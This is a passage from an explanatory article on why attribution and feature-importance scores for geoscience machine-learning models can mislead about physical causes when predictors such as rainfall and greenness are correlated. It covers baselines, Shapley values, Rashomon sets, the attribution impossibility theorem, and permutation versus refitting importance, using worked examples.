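# Explaining geoscience models with correlated predictors: why attribution scores can mislead about physical causes

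## What is an attribution score, and why do climate predictors vary together?

An attribution score is the share of one model prediction that an explanation method assigns to one of the model's inputs. Geoscientists compute these scores for machine-learning models of floods, wildfire, plant growth and climate because the models are too complicated to understand by inspection. A random forest, for example, averages the outputs of hundreds of decision trees. *Applications of Explainable artificial intelligence in Earth system science* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) counted 285 Earth science publications that had used explanation methods by the end of 2023. One purpose it lists is scientific insight, where researchers use the scores as clues to how the physical system works. The scores can mislead them when the inputs vary together, as rainfall, temperature and vegetation usually do.

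### Three claims behind one high score

Kuhn-Régnier, Voulgarakis and colleagues (2021), in *The importance of antecedent vegetation and drought conditions*, trained random forests to predict how much of each grid cell on the world's land surface burns in a given month. One forest had fifteen predictors, or input variables, including maximum temperature, the longest run of days without wetting rain, and the greenness of the vegetation, which satellites measure as the fraction of usable sunlight that plants absorb. The researchers scored every predictor with four methods and combined the results. For this forest, the current month's greenness ranked first, the longest dry spell second and maximum temperature fourth (Kuhn-Régnier et al., 2021, supplement).

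The scores are direct evidence that the model's predictions depend heavily on greenness, since they come from the model's own outputs, but they describe only that particular model. When the researchers trained another model on current conditions only, without greenness or dryness from earlier months, current greenness fell to eighth place, behind tree cover and three other satellite measures of vegetation. That model was also less accurate, explaining about 58% of the variance in data held back from training, compared with 69% for the best model with fifteen predictors.

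The reader might instead conclude that greenness carries information about burned area. This claim about the data is also well supported, though other predictors may carry the same information. When Kuhn-Régnier and colleagues cut their predictors from fifty to the top fifteen, the explained variance fell only from 70.1% to 68.5%. They put the small drop down to strong correlations between the predictors they removed and those they kept. *Disentangled Feature Importance* (2025) makes the general point that several correlated inputs may each deserve credit, because each may carry the same predictive signal.

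The ranking gives very little support to the claim that greenness is a driver, a variable whose change would physically change the outcome. In the fitted forests, high greenness in earlier months goes with more burning, and high greenness in the current month goes with less. Kuhn-Régnier and colleagues attribute this to past growth leaving fuel behind, while plants that are green now are moist and burn poorly. If so, current greenness is at least partly a proxy, a predictor that is useful because it tracks something else that acts on the outcome, in this case fuel moisture. Fire also affects greenness, because a fire early in the month strips the leaves and lowers that month's value. The researchers accept that this effect could be significant in the savannahs of Africa and northern Australia, where around 10% of a grid cell may burn in a month. If a land manager clears a hillside, current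 greenness drops while the earlier months' values stay the same, so the fitted relationship points to more fire even though the fuel is gone.

The field's vocabulary can blur the distinction between predictors and causes. Kuhn-Régnier and colleagues themselves write of "driver variables (predictors)". *From Wildfire Severity to Snow Persistence* (2026), a study of snow cover after California's 2020 Creek Fire, makes the distinction explicit. It reports that terrain received 56.9% of the total attribution, climate 33.6% and the fire itself 9.5%, but warns that these shares describe the fitted model and do not mean that terrain caused 56.9% of the variation in snow. The two highest scores went to elevation and temperature. Because mountains get colder with height, the split between the "terrain" and "climate" shares depends partly on how the model happened to use these two correlated predictors.

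### Attribution, sensitivity, importance and the baseline

Sensitivity is how much the prediction changes when a predictor changes slightly. Suppose a model adds half a square kilometre of burned area for every dry day in the month. Its sensitivity to dry days is 0.5 km² per day, whatever the month. The attribution score for a month with 20 dry days is another matter, because it needs something to compare the 20 with. Against a month with no dry days the score is 10 km². Against an average month with 12 it is 4 km², and against a drought month with 25 it is −2.5 km². The reference input is the baseline, and it can be a single state or a whole dataset. For a linear model with weights *w*, Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2022), in *Carefully choose the baseline*, give the rule as

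$$\text{attribution}_i = w_i\,(x_i-\hat{x}_i),$$

where *x̂* is the baseline. People who simply multiply each weight by its input have chosen a baseline of zero, often without noticing.

In nonlinear models, sensitivity and attribution can differ greatly. Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, trained a neural network to forecast the Lorenz-63 system, a three-variable model of chaotic convection. They compared the network's sensitivities with attribution scores from methods that have a built-in baseline. The two sets of signed values were close to uncorrelated, with coefficients between −0.08 and 0.02.

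Importance is how much a predictor contributes to a model's accuracy over a whole dataset. Studies often use the same word for the average size of a predictor's attribution scores, ignoring their signs. If a model has used a predictor to fit noise, that predictor can change predictions a lot, and so have a large average score, while adding nothing to accuracy. Ignoring the signs does, however, keep opposite effects from cancelling out. *BuRNN (v1.0)* (Lampe, Gudmundsson and colleagues, 2026) presents a neural network for global burned area and explains it with some 14 billion scores. Rain a year before a fire can help fuel grow, while rain just before it usually suppresses burning, and these effects would cancel in a signed average. The researchers therefore averaged absolute values, which loses the direction of every effect.

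Mamalakis and colleagues showed how much the result depends on the baseline by explaining a single prediction four times. Their network takes a map of one year's surface temperatures from a climate simulation and estimates the global mean temperature due to external influences such as greenhouse gases and sunlight, leaving out natural fluctuations. The prediction they explained was 15.4°C, for the simulated year 2022.

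| Baseline map | Network output for the baseline | Total the scores must add up to | Where the scores stood out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero everywhere | about 0°C | 15.4°C | Mainly between 55°S and 55°N |
| Average of 1850–1880 | 14.1°C | 1.3°C | Himalayas, eastern Asia, the Americas, mid-latitude oceans |
| The year 2025 | 15.7°C | −0.3°C | North Pacific, Southern Ocean |
| Average of 2070–2100 | 18°C | −2.6°C | Himalayas, eastern Asia, North America, North Pacific, Southern Ocean |

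The two explanation methods in the study gave almost identical maps whenever they used the same baseline, so the differences between the rows come from the choice of baseline. For example, the Himalayas help explain why 2022 was warmer than the nineteenth century, but they have little to do with why the Earth is warmer than freezing.

Lampe and colleagues used the global mean of each predictor as the baseline for their burned-area network. Rainfall will therefore get a low score in a region where it is near the global mean, even if fires there depend on rain.

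### The Shapley value

One of the methods in the temperature study belongs to SHAP, a family of methods that compute or approximate Shapley values for model predictions. The Shapley value comes from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 as a way to divide the proceeds of a cooperative game among the players. In a model the players are the predictors, and the proceeds are the difference between the prediction and the output at the baseline. For a set *N* of predictors, the score of predictor *i* is

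$$\varphi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|N|-|S|-1)!}{|N|!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr].$$

Here *S* is a group of predictors that does not include *i*, and |*S*| is the number of predictors in it. The value function *v*(*S*) is the model's output when only the predictors in *S* are available, so the square bracket is the change in output when *i* is added to *S*. The fraction weights this change by the probability that exactly the predictors in *S* come before *i* when all the predictors are added one at a time in random order. The Shapley value of *i* is therefore the average change in output from adding *i*, over all possible orders.

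Two predictors can be added to a model in only two orders. Suppose a model of plant growth predicts 18 units for some month with both rain and greenness, 16 with rain alone, 14 with greenness alone, and 10 with neither. Rain adds 6 if it comes first and 4 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is the average, 5. Greenness adds 4 if it comes first and 2 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 3. The two values add up to 8, the difference between the prediction with both predictors and the prediction with neither.

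Correlation between predictors affects the scores through *v*, which the formula takes as given. A random forest or a neural network cannot run without a value for greenness, so getting the figure of 16 for rain alone required filling in greenness values, and the formula does not specify which ones to use. Marginal methods draw them without regard to how much it rained, while conditional methods draw values that are plausible given the rain. Suppose a different choice had produced 17 for rain alone instead of 16. Rain would then score 5.5 and greenness 2.5, even though the model, the month and the prediction are the same. Both pairs of scores satisfy the formula exactly. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a mathematical survey of these methods, describes the debate over the value function as ongoing. If rain and greenness were independent, the marginal and conditional choices would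 agree.

### Why climate predictors move together

Much of the correlation in monthly data comes from the calendar. Take two series, each standardised to variance 1, that each owe 80% of their variance to the same seasonal cycle, while the remaining 20% is independent:

$$X_1=\sqrt{0.8}\,s+\sqrt{0.2}\,e_1,\qquad X_2=\sqrt{0.8}\,s+\sqrt{0.2}\,e_2.$$

The two series share only the season *s*, so their correlation is √0.8 × √0.8 = 0.8, even though neither affects the other. If the cycle is a smooth wave, a lag of one month between them lowers the correlation to about 0.69, a lag of three months to zero, and a lag of six months to −0.8. The supplement by Kuhn-Régnier and colleagues shows especially strong positive correlations in the fire data between variables dated a multiple of twelve months apart. The researchers therefore replaced values from a year or more earlier with differences between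 matching calendar months.

Seasonality also affects predictors that look physical. *Transformers vs. Recurrent Models for Estimating Forest Gross Primary Production* (2025) compares networks that estimate the carbon uptake of forests, and finds that solar radiation is the most important input, ahead of optical satellite images and surface temperature. The radiation term combines solar geometry with the site's location, and the study attributes its importance partly to the fact that it encodes place and season. Light powers photosynthesis, but anything else that varies with latitude and time of year could also contribute to radiation's top ranking, and the ranking does not separate those influences from the effect of light.

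Subtracting the average seasonal cycle would reduce the correlation in the worked example to zero. In real data some correlation would remain, because one weather system changes several variables at once. A stationary area of high pressure, for example, brings clear skies, heat, dry air and no rain, often for weeks. Researchers also add indices calculated from those same variables. *Forecasting carbon-risk hotspots ahead of the extreme 2026 El Niño* (2026) predicts burned area from temperature, precipitation, wind speed and the Fire Weather Index, a formula that combines temperature, humidity, wind and rain, so a heatwave affects at least two of the model's inputs. In the burned-area network of Lampe and colleagues, the Fire Weather Index and maximum temperature had the largest effects across the world's regions. The researchers point out that vegetation was at a disadvantage in this comparison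 because its influence was spread over many more variables, each of which received a smaller score.

Vegetation is also correlated with climate predictors because plants respond to the weather. *Long-Term Probabilistic Forecast of Vegetation Conditions Using Climate Attributes* (2026) tested which months of weather best account for August greenness in the Four Corners region of the American Southwest. The best-fitting model used average precipitation from January to August and average vapour pressure deficit (a measure of how strongly hot, dry air draws water out of leaves) from July to August. August greenness therefore partly reflects the year's rain and the summer's heat, so a model that uses rain and greenness as separate predictors receives some of the same information about rainfall twice.

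The land also affects the weather. Plants and moist soil release water vapour, which cools the surface and can feed later rain. *Functional data decomposition reveals unexpectedly strong soil moisture-precipitation coupling* (2025) reports a strong link between soil moisture and rainfall over the Great Plains. The same study tests its method on a known equation for plant growth, with net radiation, soil moisture, temperature and wind as inputs. It estimates a "correlative" contribution for each input separately from its "structural" one, since the inputs can still vary together even when the equation is complete.

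Conditions often change slowly across space. Kuhn-Régnier and colleagues found, for example, that burned area stays correlated over roughly 900 km. When they excluded all training data within that distance of a test location, the share of variance explained there by their greenness-based random forest fell to 10–40%. Part of its accuracy had come from nearby training data, although they note that the exclusion also forces the model to extrapolate and so makes the estimate too pessimistic. When a network takes a whole map as input, each grid cell is a predictor, and the cells around it are nearly copies of it.

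The choice of grid also affects how strongly predictors correlate. *Interpretable Patch-Based Deep Learning for Wildfire Spread Prediction from Ensemble Simulations* (2026) measures the clustering of landscape variables with Moran's *I*, which is near 0 when neighbouring cells are unrelated and approaches 1 when they are alike. Fuel and vegetation variables had moderate scores, between 0.25 and 0.35. With larger cells, though, correlations between the different measures of vegetation continuity were mostly above 0.95. Predictors this closely correlated are collinear, so their separate effects are hard to estimate from the data. Routine processing can strengthen the correlations further. Kuhn-Régnier and colleagues, for example, brought coarser datasets onto their fine grid by copying the nearest value, which gives neighbouring cells identical numbers.

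Predictors can also be correlated across oceans. During an El Niño, the surface of the tropical Pacific warms and rainfall shifts. Indonesia tends to dry out while the coast of Peru gets heavy rain. Temperature, rain and vegetation in places thousands of kilometres apart then depart from normal in the same months. Weather data from one of these places could therefore help a model predict fire in another, even if neither place directly affects the other.

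### A two-predictor example

A correlation coefficient does not reveal which of these processes produced it, and in real data several operate at once. An artificial case with a known answer is easier to reason about. Let *P* be precipitation and *V* greenness, both standardised to mean 0 and variance 1 and jointly normal, with correlation *r*. The outcome is

$$Y=P+\varepsilon,$$

where *ε* is noise with variance 1, independent of both predictors. *Y* could stand for any quantity that rises with rain, such as the flow of a river. Read as a physical mechanism, the equation makes rain a driver and greenness not: anyone who changed *V* and left *P* alone would see no change in *Y*.

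Greenness still predicts the outcome. If *r* is 0.8, then in months when rain is one standard deviation above normal, greenness averages 0.8 standard deviations above normal, with a standard deviation of 0.6. *Y* has a variance of 2, of which rain explains half. Greenness alone explains *r*²/2, or 32%, and its correlation with *Y* is 0.57, which would be a good result in many field studies. The asymmetry shows only when both predictors are available. Adding *P* to a prediction based on *V* cuts the variance of the prediction error from 1.36 to 1, while adding *V* to a prediction based on *P* leaves it at 1.

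## Why do equally accurate models credit different predictors?

When rain and greenness correlate strongly, they carry almost the same information about an outcome, so many different models can predict it about equally well. Training produces one of these models, and which one it produces can determine which predictor gets the credit before anyone applies an explanation method.

### Three models, one prediction

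Take the example with rain *P* and greenness *V* again, and raise their correlation from 0.8 to *r* = 0.95. The outcome is still *Y* = *P* + *ε*, with noise of variance 1, so rain remains the driver and greenness a proxy. Consider models of the form

$$f=(1-a)P+aV,$$

where *a* is the weight on greenness. The prediction error is *Y* − *f* = *ε* + *a*(*P* − *V*). The gap *P* − *V* has variance 1 + 1 − 2*r* = 0.1 and is independent of the noise, so the mean squared error is 1 + 0.1*a*². Since *Y* has variance 2, the share of variance that the model explains is

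$$R^2=1-\frac{1+0.1a^2}{2}=0.5-0.05a^2.$$

For a month with *P* = *V* = 1 and a baseline of zero, each attribution score is the weight times the input.

| Model | Mean squared error | *R*² | Prediction | Score of rain | Score of greenness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *f* = *P* | 1 | 0.50 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| *f* = *V* | 1.1 | 0.45 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| *f* = (*P* + *V*)/2 | 1.025 | 0.49 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Each pair of scores correctly describes its own model. The month, baseline, scoring rule and prediction are the same in every row, so the scores differ only because the weights do. A researcher who ended up with *f* = *V* would give greenness all the credit and would not suspect a problem, because the model's *R*² is only 0.05 below the best possible.

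The models agree only while rain and greenness move together. If irrigation kept a field green through a dry month, with *P* = −1 and *V* = 1, the first model would predict −1 and the second 1. Test data from the same region rarely contain such months. In *Revisiting Rashomon*, D'Amour (2021) calls this underspecification, meaning that accuracy on held-out data does not determine how a model processes its inputs. He suggests using subject-matter knowledge to narrow the choice of models.

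### What a short record can separate

With unlimited data, a regression on both predictors would find the true weights, 1 for rain and 0 for greenness. With a limited record, it has to estimate rain's weight from the occasions when rain departs from what greenness would suggest. The part of rain that greenness does not predict has a variance of only 1 − *r*² = 0.0975. For *n* independent observations and noise variance *σ*², the variance of the estimated weight is therefore about

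$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat w_P)\approx\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\cdot\frac{1}{1-r^2}.$$

The last factor is the variance inflation factor. Here it is 10.3, so collinearity makes the variance of the estimate 10.3 times what it would be with uncorrelated predictors.

If the record has 40 independent annual values, each weight's standard error would be 0.16 without the correlation and is 0.51 with it. An estimate anywhere between 0 and 2 for rain, or between −1 and 1 for greenness, would therefore not be surprising. Rain's *t*-statistic, the estimate divided by its standard error, would typically be about 2 instead of 6. *Mathematical Theory of Collinearity Effects on Machine Learning Variable Importance Measures* (Bladen, Cutler and Wisler, 2025) derives the same kind of shrinkage for any number of equally correlated predictors. The researcher would need about 410 years of data to recover the lost precision.

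When the regression underestimates rain's weight, it also tends to overestimate greenness's by almost the same amount. The sum of the weights therefore has a standard error of only 0.16, but the standard error of their difference is 1.0, as large as the true difference. The regression would give greenness the larger weight in roughly one in six 40-year records. Monthly data would supply 480 values instead of 40, but dry and warm spells persist from month to month, so the number of independent observations would grow by much less.

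### The Rashomon set and equifinality

In 2001 the statistician Leo Breiman named this multiplicity of good models after *Rashomon*, Akira Kurosawa's film in which a crime appears from four conflicting perspectives. The set of near-equal models is now the Rashomon set. Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, define it, with *δ* here for the tolerance, as

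$$\mathcal R_\delta=\{f\in\mathcal F: L(f)\le L^*+\delta\},$$

where *F* is a class of models, *L* is the prediction error and *L*\* is the lowest error any model in the class achieves.

In the example, a tolerance of 0.1 in mean squared error allows every value of *a* from −1 to 1. At *a* = −1 the model is *f* = 2*P* − *V*. It also predicts 1 in the month above and has an *R*² of 0.45, but gives rain a score of 2 and greenness a score of −1. Even the sign of greenness's contribution therefore differs between models in the set. A tolerance of 0.01 would limit greenness's weight to between −0.32 and 0.32, so every model in the set would depend mainly on rain.

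Under this definition, the researcher chooses the tolerance. One sensible guide is the smallest difference in error that the test data can detect. On 40 held-out years, the expected difference in mean squared error between *f* = *P* and *f* = *V* is 0.1, with a standard error of 0.10. It would take about 170 held-out years for the difference to reach twice its standard error. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (2018) offers a broader reading, in which the set represents the models that analysts might reach if they measured, filtered or processed the data differently. Climate teams often differ in this way, using different grids, gap-filling methods and satellite products.

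Hydrologists have a related concept called equifinality, in which different configurations of a model reproduce the observations equally well, so the observations cannot identify a single mechanism. It applies to a model's internal parameters and processes as well as its use of predictors. Gikalo, Reimers and colleagues (2026), in *Non-Interfering Asymmetric AdamW Updates for Constrained Exploration of Equifinality in Hybrid Models*, studied it in a model of the water and carbon cycles that combines physical equations with neural networks. Observations constrain the total water that land returns to the air, but not how much of it passes through plants and how much evaporates from soil and wet leaves. Ten versions of the model that differed only in their random seeds, the numbers that start the random parts of training, gave similar estimates of the plants' share, with a spread of 0.031. The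 researchers then trained ten versions with an added term that pushed these estimates apart while protecting the fit. The spread rose to 0.491, about half the possible range, and all ten still fitted the test data better than the worst of the original versions. Agreement between random seeds is therefore weak evidence that the data determine the answer.

More simulations do not necessarily help either. *Optimizing Objective Model Calibration Approaches using Single Column Models* (2026) tuned a simplified atmosphere model in tests where the true parameter values were known. The best-fitting parameter sets were still far from the true values, with normalised errors of 0.3 to 0.4, and a larger ensemble only changed which set fit best.

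### How training picks one model

Neural networks usually learn by gradient descent, which starts from random weights and adjusts them in small steps that lower the error. In the two-predictor example, the error depends strongly on the sum of the weights and barely on their difference, so gradient descent corrects the sum 39 times faster (the ratio of 1 + *r* to 1 − *r*). If both weights start at zero and training stops when the sum has covered 99% of the distance to its final value, the difference has covered only 11%. The weights are then 0.55 for rain and 0.44 for greenness, with an *R*² of 0.49. If the weights start at −0.5 for rain and 0.5 for greenness, the same amount of training brings them to 0.11 and 0.88, with an *R*² of 0.46. Longer training would bring both runs to the same answer, but practitioners often stop early to avoid fitting noise.

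Apicella and colleagues measured this effect by training pools of 100 networks, varying one source of randomness at a time: the initial weights, the order of the training data, or dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training. They then compared which features had the highest attribution scores in pairs of similarly accurate networks that gave the same answer for the same example. On three tabular datasets of speech, handwriting and waveforms, changing the initial weights generally produced the least agreement. On two image datasets, agreement varied less between the sources of randomness. Changing the initial weights also tended to produce smaller Rashomon sets on the tabular data, because accuracy varied more. The number of similarly accurate models is therefore a poor guide to how much their explanations differ.

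Regularisation, a penalty on large weights, makes the choice more systematic. Ridge regression penalises the sum of the squared weights. Two weights of 0.5 incur half the penalty of a single weight of 1, so ridge favours splitting the weight between predictors. In the example, adding 0.1 times that sum to the mean squared error moves the best weights from 1 and 0 to 0.64 and 0.31, and *R*² falls by less than 0.01. The lasso penalises the sum of the absolute weights, so splitting the weight doesn't reduce the penalty. When two predictors are nearly identical, the lasso tends to keep whichever happens to fit the sample slightly better and drop the other. A ridge user and a lasso user could therefore publish very different but perfectly reproducible scores from the same record.

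Bladen and colleagues point out that when two predictors are nearly identical, a regression with a weight of 2 on each predicts almost the same as one with a weight of 4 on either alone. Regression estimates the weights jointly, whereas a decision tree splits the data on one predictor at a time, choosing whichever gives the largest immediate improvement. A few data points can therefore determine which of two nearly identical predictors the tree uses.

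Gradient boosting, which builds trees one after another and fits each to the errors that remain, can magnify an early choice. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) explain in *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* that if the first tree splits on rain, it removes part of the signal that rain and greenness share, and what remains slightly favours rain again. They tested this with five equally important predictors that had pairwise correlations of 0.9. As they added trees to a single model, its importance scores became steadily more concentrated on one of the five, so making a boosted model bigger does not fix an arbitrary ranking. The trend did not appear when they averaged scores over independently trained models with the same total number of trees.

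Random forests, like those in the burned-area study by Kuhn-Régnier and colleagues, train their trees independently, so an early choice in one tree does not influence the others. Many forests also consider only a random subset of the predictors at each split. When that subset contains greenness but not rain, the tree uses greenness. The forest then divides the credit between them fairly reproducibly, but in the example it regularly credits greenness, which has no physical effect.

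### The attribution impossibility theorem

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) proved in *The Attribution Impossibility* that no ranking method can remove this conflict entirely. Their theorem concerns rankings of predictors by an overall attribution score, such as the average absolute SHAP value. A ranking is *faithful* to a model if it places one predictor above another whenever that model's scores do. It is *stable* if it stays the same whichever trained model is used, and *complete* if it orders every pair of predictors without ties. No ranking can have all three properties if one of the trained models scores one predictor above another and a different model scores them the other way round.

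In the proof, one model scores rain above greenness and another does the reverse. A complete ranking has to put one above the other, say rain above greenness. If the ranking is stable, it also applies to the second model, so it is not faithful to that model's scores. Ranking greenness above rain contradicts the first model instead. The researchers checked the proof by computer using the proof language Lean.

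The argument depends mainly on the premise that the two opposing models exist. Caraker and colleagues show this for interchangeable predictors, meaning that swapping them leaves the joint distribution of predictors and outcome unchanged. If a model scores the two predictors unequally, swapping its inputs produces an equally accurate model with the scores reversed. If the training procedure also treats the two predictors alike, each order is equally likely, so two independently trained models disagree about the order with probability 1/2.

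Their simulations are consistent with this. They trained boosted trees to predict a weighted sum of two correlated predictors and a third one, plus noise. When both correlated predictors had an effect of 1, pairs of models ranked them in opposite orders 48–52% of the time at correlations from 0.5 to 0.95. With effects of 1.5 and 0.5, that rate fell to zero at every correlation tested.

That last result may be unreliable, because another table in the same paper reports 27% disagreement for the same difference in effects at a correlation of 0.95, and 48% at 0.99. The results also conflict at a correlation of 0.9 with effects of 1.1 and 0.9, where one set of simulations gives 48% disagreement and another gives none. The simulations support the general pattern that unequal effects make a ranking more stable and stronger correlation makes it less stable, but they don't give a dependable threshold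 for either the difference in effects or the correlation.

Real data show the same pattern. In a medical dataset of tumour measurements, two measures of size with a correlation of 0.98 swapped ranks in importance in 48% of comparisons. Another pair, with a correlation of 0.82 but clearly different importance, swapped in only 2%. Part of the instability arose because the test data changed with the random seed. Keeping the test data the same reduced the number of unstable pairs from 162 to 102 out of 435.

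### Do climate predictors meet the assumptions?

Neighbouring grid cells over open ocean are nearly interchangeable, as are two satellite products that measure the same vegetation. Rain and greenness are not, because swapping them in the model *f* = *P* raises the mean squared error from 1 to 1.1. With enough data and complete training, rain would therefore reliably rank first. The theorem matters for such pairs because records are short. A 40-year record cannot rule out *f* = *V*, and the contradiction in the proof applies as long as both models remain acceptable. Consistent with this, *Can we Agree?* (2023) found that explanations agree more across near-equal models as training data increases.

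A ranking of unequal predictors can also be perfectly stable and still put the proxy first. Suppose rain gauges add an independent error with a variance of 0.2, so that measured rain correlates at only 0.91 with true rainfall, while greenness still correlates at 0.95. A regression on the two standardised predictors gives greenness a weight of 0.64 and measured rain 0.36, and a longer record only makes these estimates more precise. Every model and every random seed could rank greenness first, although it still has no effect on the outcome.

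The theorem's basic contradiction requires only one pair of predictors and two acceptable models that disagree about them. Its numerical extensions apply less well to geoscience data because they assume groups of equally correlated predictors that are independent of all other groups, and a shared seasonal cycle breaks that independence. For boosted trees, the idealised calculation predicts that the favoured predictor in a pair outscores the other by a factor of 1/(1 − *r*²), or 10.3 at a correlation of 0.95. In the paper's simulations, the corresponding ratio of split counts was only about 2, both for trees with a single split and for trees six levels deep.

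Fixing the random seed does not solve the problem either. When Caraker and colleagues switched off all random sampling in their boosting program, 50 runs gave identical rankings. When they trained on 50 different subsamples of the data, 45 pairs of predictors became unstable. If a climate study fixes its seed, anyone can reproduce its ranking, but adding a few more years of data may still reverse it.

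### Reporting ties and averaging over models

A researcher can avoid the contradiction by giving up one of the three properties. Someone checking why a particular flood model issued a false alarm needs scores that are faithful to that model, even if retraining it would change them. Someone asking what the data show about rain and greenness can give up completeness and report a tie. The tie means only that the analysis has not ranked the two predictors; their physical effects may still differ, as they do in the running example.

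Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging the scores over many independently trained models. Interchangeable predictors then have equal expected scores. Two finite averages are almost never exactly equal, so the researchers add a test. For *M* models, let *d* be the average difference between the two scores and *s* its standard deviation across models. They treat the pair as tied when

$$Z=\frac{|d|}{s/\sqrt M}<1.96.$$

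The researchers calculate that reducing the chance of a reversed order to 5% takes about 2.71*s*²/*d*² models. If the difference is half the standard deviation, 11 models are enough. If it is 0.15 standard deviations, as for the two tumour measures, it takes about 120. In practice, the order of those two still changed in 30% of comparisons between averages of 25 models. It never changed with averages of 50, but that is weak evidence because the researchers had only 50 models.

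The test has a weakness that matters for short climate records. *Z* grows with the square root of the number of models, which is limited only by computing time. A difference of 0.15 standard deviations gives *Z* = 0.75 with 25 models, a tie, and *Z* = 3 with 400 models, a clear ranking, even though the rainfall record is no longer. Retraining on the same record averages out the randomness of training but does not reduce the record's sampling error, including the standard error of 0.51 in the regression above. To capture sampling error, each model would have to train on a different resample of the record, preferably in blocks of whole years so that persistent weather stays together.

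Averaging scores over models shows how much credit each predictor gets on average under one training procedure, but the average may not describe any single model. For example, the mean of the scores (1, 0) and (0, 1) is (0.5, 0.5), which fits neither *f* = *P* nor *f* = *V*. The average also need not be closer than a single model's scores to the physical truth, which is (1, 0) in this example. It also depends on whether the scores keep their signs. The models *f* = *V* and *f* = 2*P* − *V* have scores of (0, 1) and (2, −1). Their signed average is (1, 0), which makes greenness look irrelevant, while the average of the absolute values is (1, 1), which makes it look as important as rain.

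An average can also hide how much the data leave undetermined, as the near-agreement among Gikalo and colleagues' random seeds did. Reporting a range avoids this. *Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees* (2022) lists every near-optimal tree in a class of simple decision trees and reports the lowest and highest importance of each predictor among them. If a predictor's lowest importance is high, every good model in the class relies on it. But separate ranges hide the trade-off between collinear predictors, since rain's weight can be low only when greenness's is high. *Variable Importance Clouds* (2019) shows the trade-off by plotting each good model as a point, with one coordinate for its reliance on each predictor. In the running example, the points would fall along a line where the two weights add to 1.

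*The Rashomon Importance Distribution* (2023) showed that existing importance measures for whole Rashomon sets can also change with the dataset. A range computed from a single 40-year climate record is therefore likely to understate the uncertainty.

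## What do permutation and refitting tests measure when predictors are correlated?

Researchers estimate a predictor's importance by removing it and measuring how much the model's error grows. The result depends on what replaces the predictor. In the example where rain *P* and greenness *V* have a correlation of 0.95, three standard procedures for removing rain from the model *f* = *P* raise the mean squared error by 2, 0.195 and 0.0975.

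### Three ways to remove rain

Permutation importance, which Breiman introduced with random forests in 2001, keeps the trained model and scrambles one column of the data:

1. Compute the model's error on a test dataset.
2. Shuffle the values of one predictor across all the rows, leaving the other predictors and the outcome in place.
3. Run the same model on the altered rows and compute the error again.
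4. Subtract the original error, and average the difference over several shuffles.

In a random forest, the software usually does this tree by tree, using the observations that each tree's training left out.

For *f* = *P*, the original error is the noise *ε*, which has a mean square of 1. After shuffling, each month has the rain *P*′ of some unrelated month. The error becomes *ε* + *P* − *P*′, which has a variance of 3, so rain's importance is 3 − 1 = 2. Always predicting the average would give a mean squared error of only 2. Shuffling is therefore worse than losing the rain data, because the model still uses rain values that are now wrong.

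Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues (2008), in *Conditional variable importance for random forests*, proposed shuffling only among similar observations. They give the example of hospitals, where complication rates and death rates rise together. The association disappears when one compares hospitals whose patients are equally ill, and a free shuffle of complication rates ignores how ill the patients are. Debeer and Strobl (2020), in *Conditional permutation importance revisited*, describe the algorithm as follows:

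1. Test which other predictors are associated with the predictor of interest, and keep those that pass a threshold set by the user.
2. In each tree, collect every value at which the tree splits one of these predictors. Extend each split across the whole data space, so that together they form a grid.
3. Shuffle the predictor of interest only within the cells of the grid, and measure the rise in error as before.

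If the cells were extremely narrow, rain values would be shuffled only among months with the same greenness. Among such months rain has a variance of only 0.0975, and the difference between two independent draws has twice that variance, so the error would rise by 0.195. Real grids are coarser, and the score would be 0.85 with a single split at average greenness or 0.45 with four equally full cells. The score therefore depends on how often the trees split on greenness. Very narrow cells may also contain only one observation, which leaves nothing to shuffle.

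Leave-one-covariate-out deletes the predictor and trains a new model using the same procedure. The importance is the new model's error minus the old one's. Without rain, the best prediction is 0.95*V*, which has a mean squared error of 1.0975, so rain scores 0.0975. This is half the conditional score because the new model uses the best estimate of rain given greenness, while the conditional shuffle uses a random draw, whose variance adds an equal amount of error.

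### Essential to the model, nearly redundant in the data

The permutation score of 2 and the refitting score of 0.0975 are both correct. The fitted model *f* = *P* uses only rain, so it fails when its rain values are wrong. A model trained on greenness without the rain data would be almost as accurate. Bladen and colleagues call what the permutation score measures predictive sensitivity, and what the refitting score measures model necessity. An agency that wants to know how a faulty rain gauge would affect its running flood model needs something close to the permutation score. If it is deciding whether to pay for the gauge at all, the refitting score is more useful.

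Permutation scores also depend on arbitrary choices made in training. The models below all have mean squared errors within the 0.1 tolerance used earlier for the Rashomon set.

| Model | Permutation, rain | Permutation, greenness | Conditional, rain | Conditional, greenness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *f* = *P* | 2 | 0 | 0.195 | 0 |
| *f* = *V* | 0 | 1.9 | 0 | 0 |
| *f* = (*P* + *V*)/2 | 0.525 | 0.475 | 0.0975 | 0 |
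| *f* = 2*P* − *V* | 7.8 | 1.9 | 0.39 | 0 |

Rain's permutation score ranges from 0 to 7.8 across models that would be hard to distinguish with a short record. The conditional columns assume a perfect conditional shuffle. Greenness always has a conditional score of zero because it adds no information about the outcome once rain is known. This is true even for *f* = *V*, which uses only greenness, because swapping greenness between two equally rainy months leaves the predictions just as accurate on average. A conditional score of zero is therefore not evidence that the model ignores a predictor.

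Refitting scores can also mislead when several predictors are nearly identical. If two satellite products measure the same vegetation, dropping only one and refitting the model barely reduces its accuracy. Each product may therefore look dispensable, although dropping both would make the model much less accurate.

For linear regression, the effect of collinearity has an exact form. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, showed that for a predictor *X* with coefficient *β* the expected scores are, up to small-sample terms,

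$$\text{permutation}=2\beta^2\operatorname{Var}(X),\qquad \text{refitting}=\beta^2\operatorname{Var}(X\mid\text{other predictors}).$$

Correlation does not enter the permutation score, but it shrinks the refitting score towards zero. Bladen and colleagues take square roots, which puts the scores on the scale of familiar regression output. The permutation score then becomes proportional to the coefficient, and the refitting score to the *t*-statistic:

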